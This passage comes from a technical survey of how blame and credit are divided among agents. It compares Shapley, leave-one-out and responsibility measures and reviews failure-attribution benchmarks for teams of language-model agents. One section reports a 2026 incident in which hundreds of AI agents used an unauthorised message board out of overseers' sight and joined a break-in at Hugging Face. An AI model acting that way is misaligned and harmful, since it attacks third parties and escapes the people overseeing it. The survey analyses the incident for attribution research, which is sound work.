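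The guarantee reduces total blame, which weakens the incentive to behave well. Average participation stayed closest to the result it would give with full information. Under marginal contribution, total blame fell to zero even when uncertainty was small.

Under all these rules, an agent's share depends only on outcomes. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, one driver runs a stop sign but could not have prevented the crash that follows. The other driver obeys the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. An outcome-based rule assigns more blame to the second driver. Changing the splitting rule would not fix this, because the value function leaves out whether anyone broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best.

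### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's own action decisive. This measure doesn't divide a total among the agents. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

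If a fix in the idealised four-agent team needs m agents to change, an agent's own change matters only after m − 1 others have changed. Each agent's responsibility is therefore 1/m, and the team's total responsibility is 4, 2, 1.33 and 1 for m = 1 to 4. Unlike marginal contribution, responsibility doesn't fall to zero when a fix needs several agents.

But the responsibility measure counts only the easiest way for an agent to become decisive. In the weighted version with a threshold of 7, agents 3 and 4 each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes decisive once the other changes. However, agents 1, 2 and 4 can reach the threshold without agent 3, and the team can't reach it without agent 4. The Shapley value accounts for this difference and gives agent 4 more than twice as much blame as agent 3.

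Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as an agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows who has it. The one who fired it has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. An investigator would use responsibility to find the cause of the death and blame to decide how the marksmen should have acted.

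### Blameworthiness and the cost of coordinating

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also take into account how hard it would have been to act differently. They first score a whole group:

group blame = (reduction in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N

The reduction comes from the best alternative the group could have coordinated, and the extra cost includes the effort of coordinating it. N sets how much cost counts as an excuse. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

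Their main example is a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish die if at least 10 people overfish. Everyone expects at least 10 others to do so, and all 100 overfish. If they had no way to coordinate, for instance because no two of them spoke the same language, the group's blame is close to 0. Suppose instead that coordination was easy and the group's blame is 1. The fish would have survived if 91 fishermen had held back, which gives:

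| Rule | Each fisherman | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | below one trillionth | practically 0 |
| Shapley | 1/100 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/91 | 1.10 |

The Banzhaf value is tiny because a random group contains about 50 of the fishermen and almost never as many as 90. In practice, it shares marginal contribution's defect of assigning almost no blame to each member of a large group that fails together.

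The Shapley value can still give surprising results when beliefs and costs differ. In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees would be good, and the bill fails. One member who voted no thinks that several members together could have pressured the others into voting yes. Under that member's beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390 and the member's own share is 0.073. A second member who voted no otherwise has the same beliefs but thinks pressure would have been less effective. This lowers the group's blame to 0.317 but raises the member's own share to 0.079, because that member's vote mattered more. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022 for not pressing the others. The members' shares don't add up to a single total because each is calculated from a different person's beliefs.

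Friedenberg and Halpern derive the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which requires an agent's blame to rise if the agent adds more to every group's blame. Strong monotonicity differs from performance monotonicity, which concerns how well the team does. Since the Shapley value is efficient, symmetric and invariant, the impossibility proof applies to it, and an agent can still get more blame for behaving better.

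Friedenberg and Halpern also describe two challenges to efficiency. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility is not always divisible, just as no single ingredient has a definite share in the flavour of a stew. The second challenge is joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one defendant pay for all the damage. This resembles leave-one-out in an AND game, where each cause gets the full credit. Friedenberg and Halpern think the better explanation is that the law considers more than blame, such as whether the other defendants can pay.

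### Responsibility for a plan and for a single run

Even with the Shapley value, the shares depend on whether one judges a whole plan or one run of it. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) call a group forward responsible if it is a smallest group that could guarantee from the start that a bad outcome is avoided. Backward responsibility depends on who could still have avoided the outcome in the run that happened.

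In one example, the bad outcome is that two coins show different sides. Player 1 first chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose a side without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, a random toss decides one coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side for the other. Players 1 and 3 together can guarantee a match, and so can players 2 and 3. If we give a value of 1 to every group that includes one of these pairs, the Shapley value assigns 2/3 to player 3 and 1/6 to each of the others. But if the game went to mode B and the coins differed, player 3 could have prevented the mismatch alone and gets all the responsibility.

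Baier and colleagues also disagree with the treatment of Suzy and Billy that was the model for pinning backup heads in GPT-2. They object to holding Billy's miss fixed, because no agent chose it, and they consider both throwers equally responsible. They argue that if two assassins shot the same person at the same moment, we would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first. This disagreement is about the value function. The only reason they give for using the Shapley value to divide responsibility is "its familiarity and its canonicity".

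### Rewards for teams of language-model agents

Developers often organise language-model agents into teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers solve them with tools such as web search. The simplest way to train such a team is to give every agent the same reward when the final answer is right, but this also rewards agents that did nothing useful.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method that adds individual credit to the shared reward and to a further reward for valid tool calls. It presents the credit as Shapley-based and gives the Shapley formula, but what it computes for each worker is

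credit of worker i = outcome − outcome with worker i masked

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is leave-one-out, not the Shapley value. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as 0, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 1 and the answer is right, the credits are:

| Workers the planner uses | SHARP credit of workers | SHARP credit of planner | Shapley credit of workers |
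|---|---|---|---|
| One that is essential | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two that are both essential | 1, 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| One essential, one useless | 1, 0 | ½ | 1, 0 |
| Two, either of which is enough | 0, 0 | 0 | ½, ½ |

The Shapley column divides credit among the workers only. In the last row, the planner loses all its individual credit when it assigns a second worker to the same job. Losing this credit discourages waste, but also independent checks, which are useful because either worker could supply the answer. The shared reward may offset this if checking makes right answers more common.

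SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of questions that require research, compared with 30.81 for the best competing method, which gives all agents the same reward. On one set, accuracy rose from 47.00 without individual credit to 47.60 with credit for the planner alone, 48.00 with credit for the workers alone and 50.76 with credit for both. These results support giving agents individual feedback, but the experiments don't test whether Shapley values work better than leave-one-out.

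After training, 12.96% of the workers had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with 0. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of this work is redundant or neutral and that future research should prune it more aggressively. But a credit of 0 doesn't justify removing all of this work, because leave-one-out also gives 0 to workers that can replace one another.

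### Do agents earn anything by duplicating work?

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using actual Shapley values, but they report no experiments. To find out how a team would do without some of its agents, they would replay the run up to the first message from a removed agent. The remaining agents would then continue from there, with a fixed baseline output in place of each removed agent's messages.

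An agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing under leave-one-out, but it can earn more under the Shapley value. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) gives the example of two identical models in an OR game, which each get a Shapley value of ½. An idle agent could therefore gain ½ by copying a colleague, much as sellers gain by copying data.

You instead measures redundancy directly, by calculating how much of a model's behaviour no fixed mixture of the other models can reproduce. The score is 0 for each of the two identical models, which correctly shows that either one is replaceable. But as with leave-one-out, an auditor has to recalculate the score after each removal.

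Yang and colleagues then divide each agent's credit among its messages. A judge labels a message s = 1 if it fits the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against that direction and 0 if it is neutral. For an agent with k messages,

credit of a message = (agent's credit) × [ 1/k + λ · (s − average s) ]

where λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has a credit of 0.6 and sends two messages labelled 1 and one labelled 0. With λ = ¼, the messages get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. The shares add up to 0.6, but the neutral message still earns something. If an agent's overall credit is negative, the signs reverse, and messages that work against its harmful contribution lose less or even gain.

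When the team fails completely, its score is 0 and the credits have to sum to 0. Yang and colleagues think this gives little guidance, so they look instead for the step where the run went wrong. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the shortfall, which is largest when the team fails completely. But measuring the shortfall requires knowing what the best joint policy would have achieved, which is hard to establish for an open-ended task.

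### The break-in at Hugging Face

A security incident in July 2026 shows how large these groups of agents can be. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Over seven days, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. METR's August report found that about 700 agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

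The investigation didn't calculate shares of blame. As an illustration only, suppose that the 700 agents were interchangeable and that any 50 of them would have been enough. Then 651 would have had to stay out to prevent the break-in, and the rules give:

| Rule | Each agent | All 700 added up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one-in | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | practically 0 | practically 0 |
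| Average participation | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Shapley | 1/700 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/651 | 1.08 |

A developer who used leave-one-out to set penalties in training would penalise no agent. The Shapley value keeps the total penalty at 1, but a penalty of 1/700 may be too small to affect what an agent learns.

Grouping agents into larger causes may make more sense. If the 700 agents were copies of one model, retraining it would change them all together. The model would then be a single cause, and every rule in the table would give it a credit of 1.

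The message board could also count as a cause. Suppose, again for illustration, that the break-in required both the board and at least 50 agents. Leave-one-out gives the board 1 and each agent 0. Under the Shapley value, the board gets the credit in every order where at least 50 agents come before it, which is true for 651 of its 701 possible positions, or about 93%. The Banzhaf value gives it almost exactly 1. Only add-one-in gives it 0, because the board alone can't cause the break-in. The other three rules assign the agents different amounts of blame, but they all rank the board first, so an engineer using any of them would start by closing or monitoring the board.

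## Finding the faulty step in a failed run of language-model agents

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developer usually has a log of the run and wants to know which step to correct. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. Most methods identify one agent and one step instead of dividing the blame, so they need a rule for choosing when a failure has several causes.

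For example, in a short run that produces a report, a researcher agent invents a fact at step 2, a checker approves it at step 4, and a writer publishes it at step 6. Steps 1, 3 and 5 are routine messages from a planner. The failure needed all three faults, as in an AND game, so correcting any one of them would have made the report correct. Leave-one-out and the degree of responsibility would both give each of these three agents a blame of 1, while the Shapley value would give each a third.

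### The earliest decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The right answer for each failure is the earliest decisive error. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failed run into a success. Earlier steps stay as they were, and later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

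The test for a decisive error is leave-one-out with a yes-or-no outcome. All three mistakes in the example are decisive, so the rule selects the earliest, made by the researcher at step 2, and discards the other two. A checker can only miss a mistake that another agent has already made, so the rule will almost never select the checker's failure to catch it, however often this happens.

Which step counts as decisive also depends on how later steps are treated after a correction. Suppose a different run contains a wrong date at step 2 and an unrelated wrong price at step 5, and either is enough to make the report fail. By the wording of Who&When, correcting step 2 also makes the later steps correct, so step 2 is decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but lets the run continue on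 its own after the correction. If the wrong price still appears, correcting step 2 alone doesn't save the report, and neither does correcting step 5 alone, so no step is decisive, just as leave-one-out gives no credit in an OR game.

The human labels in Who&When may follow neither version. Annotators had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and the instructions allowed for some subjectivity. Annotators could disagree, for example, about whether inventing a fact is worse than failing to check it. The three annotators, all experts, spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

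Recent methods also differ in how they choose which step to blame when several corrections would work. *DCFA* (2026) defends the earliest decisive error as the most actionable point for repair. *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each error explains the failure. In one of its examples, an error spreads from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and the method names step 16. Liao and colleagues use preset principles to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that only passed it on. Their method has the best step-level accuracy on Who&When, but that accuracy measures only how well it predicts the benchmark's labels.

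### The missed recovery

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark of 220 failures. They look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, given the agents' roles. An early mistake doesn't count as the faulty step if a later agent is still responsible for catching it. In their illustration, a verifier misses a fact that was hallucinated two steps earlier, and they attribute the failure to the verifier. Under this rule, the faulty step in the example run is the checker's at step 4.

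Their formal definition doesn't mention roles:

failure step = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails

Looking for the step at which failure became inevitable can give another answer. After step 4, the writer could still have left out the invented fact. If that counts as a feasible continuation, failure became inevitable only at step 6, and the writer is at fault. Deciding which continuations are feasible is harder with language models because their outputs are partly random, so almost any continuation has some chance of happening. To find the checker at fault, one has to decide beforehand that catching the error was the checker's job and not the writer's. It is reasonable to consider whose job it was, and purely outcome-based rules leave this out, but the log of a run can't always settle it.

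The two benchmarks may differ less in practice than in their definitions. Chen and colleagues used a different rule from Who&When, but the mix of agents named as responsible was similar in both. Two of the three systems they studied also appear in Who&When. The rules may rarely give different answers on real failures, or annotators may make similar judgements whatever the formal definition.

### Resampling a step

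To test step k, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps all earlier steps as they were, samples a new action from the same model at step k, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times and records how often the run still fails. The effect of step k is how much the probability of failure falls compared with the actual run. The method doesn't require anyone to specify what the correct action would have been.

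Suppose the researcher invents a fact 20% of the time, the checker misses an invented fact 50% of the time, and the writer publishes whatever it receives. The actual run failed, so its probability of failure counts as 1.

| Step resampled | Probability of failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (planner) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 (researcher) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 (planner) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 (checker) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
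| 5 (planner) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 (writer) | 1 | 0 |

The planner's message at step 1 has as large an effect as the invented fact, because resampling it also reruns the researcher and the checker. Choosing the step with the largest effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is the checker's step, step 4.

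The answer can depend on how many reruns the developer does. If the writer left out the invented fact 10% of the time, step 6 would have an effect of 0.1. Twenty reruns might not distinguish this effect from zero, but 200 almost certainly would, and the writer would then be at fault under the rule.

The tool can also compute Shapley values. Here v(S) is the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their actual actions and the model redraws all the others. That probability is 0.1 if the model redraws everything, 0.5 if only the researcher's action stays, 0.2 if only the checker's approval stays, and 1 if both stay. The total effect to divide is therefore 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

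| Rule | Researcher | Checker | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Add-one-in | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Adding steps in the order they happened | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each step's credit in the last row is its own resampling effect minus that of the next step. Only this row ranks the checker first. The same tool can therefore identify the checker as the faulty step under its point-of-commitment rule and assign the researcher twice as much blame as the checker under the Shapley value.

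Resampling assigns the writer no blame because the writer would publish the fact every time. Who&When counts the writer's step as decisive because its test replaces that step with a correct action. Resampling measures what an agent would probably do on another try, while correction measures what it could have done. Resampling therefore assigns no blame to an agent that makes the same mistake every time, even though that agent may need fixing most.

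### A failure that needs two bad steps

Shah checked the Shapley calculation on an artificial run with three steps, which fails only if two particular steps are both bad. Both are bad in the actual run, and the reported total implies that either one, when redrawn, is bad again with probability 0.3. The value function is then:

- Both steps redrawn: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- One step kept and the other redrawn: 0.3.
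- Both steps kept: 1.

Leave-one-out redraws one step and keeps the other, so each step gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Add-one-in compares keeping one step with redrawing both, so each gets 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. With two steps, each step's Shapley value is the average of these two numbers.

| Rule | Each bad step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Add-one-in | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Shapley | 0.455 | 0.91 |
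| Shah's Shapley estimates | 0.44 and 0.45 | 0.909 with the third step |

The true total is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and only the Shapley credits add up to it. The third step plays no part in the failure, and its small estimated credit is sampling error.

This is good evidence that the estimator calculates Shapley values correctly, but it doesn't show that equal shares are the right answer, because the target was the Shapley value. The point-of-commitment rule would select the later step, although the two steps have exactly the same role and differ only in their order. Resampling the earlier step redraws both and has an effect of 0.91, while resampling the later one has an effect of 0.7.

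### Do experts agree on the faulty step?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MP-Bench, which lets experts give more than one answer. Three experts independently read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. They also explained each choice and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

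The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them. It then runs a language model on each log three times, ranks the model's answers in the same way, and compares the two rankings with a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built agent systems, where random guessing scored 0.13. On automatically generated systems, Claude scored 0.79 and random guessing scored 0.31.

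These results look much better than those for Who&When, where the best of the original methods found the right step only 14.2% of the time and some did worse than random guessing. The MP-Bench paper concludes that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one right answer. But its test also uses newer models, combines several attempts and gives partial credit. The paper doesn't score the same answers under both the single-answer and multiple-answer systems, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from accepting several answers.

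Other researchers have raised accuracy without changing the answer key. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added step numbers to the Who&When logs and included a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built systems rose from 6% to 24%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose from 17% to 30% when the model could see each agent's inputs and the system's setup as well as the agents' outputs. Poor prompts and missing information therefore explain some of the low scores.

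Ambiguous answers probably account for some of the rest. When Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 failures from Who&When, they considered the official answer uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had tried several approaches in one run, each with its own mistake. In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error. In this small sample, GPT-5 matched the official answer in 53% of the certain cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

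Experts can agree much more often under other conditions. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) asked two annotators to find the earliest decisive error in each of 102 failed coding runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | MP-Bench | TrajAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 289, by teams of agents | 102, by single coding agents |
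| Steps an expert could choose | Any number | One |
| Guidance on what counts as an error | Deliberately open | Shared written criteria |
| Agreement | All three experts marked 16.2% of the marked steps | Kappa of 0.78 |

The two agreement figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues also started with 500 runs and removed those with unclear tasks or unfair tests. They then kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests could point to separate mistakes. The high agreement shows that experts can apply the earliest-error rule consistently to failures chosen to have one main cause, but not that most failures have one main cause.

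Wang and colleagues also checked the labels by intervention. In 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators corrected the labelled step, kept everything before it, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. This is strong evidence that the labelled steps mattered, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove any of them was the only cause. In the example with the invented fact, a benchmark could pass the same test whether it labelled the researcher, the checker or the writer.

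### Listing every minimal repair

A developer could also list every repair that works, without choosing among them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, call a set of messages a minimal repair if replacing all of them with correct versions makes the run succeed, and replacing only some of them doesn't. The minimal repair family is the list of all such sets up to a chosen size. For two messages u and v, there are two cases with interactions:

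| Minimal repair family | Meaning | Shapley value of each repair |
|---|---|---|
| {u}, {v} | Either repair is enough | ½ |
| {u, v} | Both repairs are necessary | ½ |

If a failure requires two faults, repairing either one prevents it, but if either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, both must be repaired. The Shapley value of each fault is the same in both cases, although a developer with time for only one repair would prevent the failure in the first case and not in the second.

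For the invented fact, the family contains three single-step sets, {2}, {4} and {6}. If additional repairs never do harm, the complete family predicts the result of every combination of repairs. It therefore keeps all the information that a single number per agent loses, although it doesn't show which repair is best.

Li and colleagues' method replays the run with one message corrected at a time, then with pairs corrected. To save time, it tests a pair only if the two messages come from different agents, don't influence each other, and feed into the same later step. On 90 artificial cases, it found the complete family every time, using 25.3 replays on average, compared with 56.3 for testing every message and every pair. Replaying only single corrections failed whenever both repairs were necessary. Choosing the two messages with the highest Shapley values found the exact family in only a third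 of cases, but the test was unfair because this method always returned two messages, even when one was enough.

The method also found every family in a trial with 24 arithmetic tasks and a small language model. But it can miss failures in a chain of agents. Suppose the researcher gives a wrong date and the writer, working from the researcher's notes, adds a wrong price. Both need correcting, but the method never tests this pair because the first message influences the second. It gave no answer in any of 30 artificial cases of this kind. The method also depends on an accurate record of which messages influenced which others. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of these links, the fraction of families it recovered exactly fell from 1.00 to 0.55. And it needs a correct version of every message it tests, which a developer often won't have before finding the fault.

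### Semantic Shapley Values from a single run

Replays cost money, and every change can lead later agents to write something different. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate credit from the original log alone:

1. List the items in the final answer that affect its score, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, with the weight of each.
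2. Have a language model trace each item back to the earlier statements it came from, and record which agent was responsible for each link.
3. Find the smallest sets of agents that are enough to support the item, and drop any set that contains a smaller one.
4. Treat the item as present whenever all members of at least one set are present. This gives a value function for the item, whose interaction terms the method divides equally.

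An agent's Semantic Shapley Value is the sum of its shares over all items, with each share multiplied by the item's weight.

Suppose a diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either C alone or A and B together can support it. The interaction terms are 10 for C, 10 for A with B, and −10 for all three together. Splitting each term equally among its members gives C 10 − 10/3 = 6.67 points, and A and B 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 points each.

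The method uses the ordinary Shapley value with a new value function. This function describes what supported the answer in this log, without checking what the other agents would have written if one had been absent. In 50 medical cases where three agents worked independently, its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.814 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out. The method used about 14 model calls per case, while the exact calculation used 96. Jiang and colleagues designed these cases so that the two kinds of Shapley value should agree in theory, so the result mainly tests how well the language model traces the statements.

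They also studied teams whose agents depend on one another. They inserted false information at one agent at a time, or removed that agent, and measured how much the final score fell. The table shows the agents' shares of the total for a team that answers medical safety questions. It omits two agents whose shares were about 1% or less on all three measures.

| Agent | Semantic Shapley Value | Fall after strong corruption | Fall after removal |
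|---|---|---|---|
| A, collects the case facts | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| C, assesses the risk | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| D, recommends the next step | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

A has the highest contribution, but removing D does by far the most damage. One likely reason is that D can partly make up for missing input from A or C, while no later agent can replace D's recommendation. Across four kinds of task, the contribution scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the damage from strong corruption and 0.81 with the damage from removal. High correlations are fairly easy to get with only five agents per team, one of which always scored zero.

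The gap was much wider in another team, where several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent had a very low Semantic Shapley Value because it added almost no content, yet corrupting it made the team's score fall sharply. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between an agent's contribution and its power over the result. An engineer who chose which agents to monitor by their contribution scores would not monitor this one.

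The same problem would affect the checker in the example. If the method traces the invented fact, the researcher and the writer would each get half the blame, because the fact came from the researcher and the writer put it in the report. The checker would probably get none, because it added no content. A method that traces what agents wrote has trouble assigning blame for what an agent failed to write.

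### Which agent gets fixed

For the run with the invented fact, the rules give a developer different targets:

| Rule | Agent named | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Researcher | Require a source for every fact |
| Missed recovery, judged by role | Checker | Make the checker look up each source |
| Latest step whose resampling matters | Checker | Make the checker look up each source |
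| Shapley value of resampled steps | Researcher, then checker | Require a source for every fact |
| Minimal repair family | Any of the three | Choose the cheapest fix |
| Semantic Shapley Value | Researcher and writer equally | Require sources from both |

None of these answers shows which fix would prevent the most failures. With the probabilities assumed earlier, an invented fact gets into 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of reports. Halving either the researcher's rate of invention or the checker's rate of misses would lower this to 5%. The better choice depends on how much work each improvement takes and on its other benefits. A better checker would also catch other agents' mistakes, while a better researcher would also help in runs that have no checker.

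A developer who applies the same rule to many runs can consistently overlook one agent's failures. Under the earliest-error rule, the developer would blame the researcher for every published invention, so the checker could miss half of the researcher's inventions without any of these failures being counted. If the developer also used the labels to set training rewards for the team, the rewards would not train the checker to catch more inventions.

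Some methods include the expected benefit of a repair in the score. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, multiply an agent's Shapley value by the estimated improvement if that agent had performed normally. The fixes their system suggested raised task success by 22.4% on average. But the second factor is a leave-one-out effect, so if two agents each make a mistake that is enough to ruin the result, both score 0.

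*DoVer* judges a diagnosis by whether a repair works. It divides a run into separate attempts at the task, proposes a fault in each, edits a message or plan, and reruns the agents from that point. This made 18% of failed runs succeed on one set of research tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of maths problems. Several edits could each fix the same run, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues consider the search for a single faulty step "often ill-posed". Their system can edit only the planner's plans and its instructions to other agents. If a web-browsing agent fails because it can't search within a page, the system can tell the planner to avoid such pages, but a developer has to add the missing ability.
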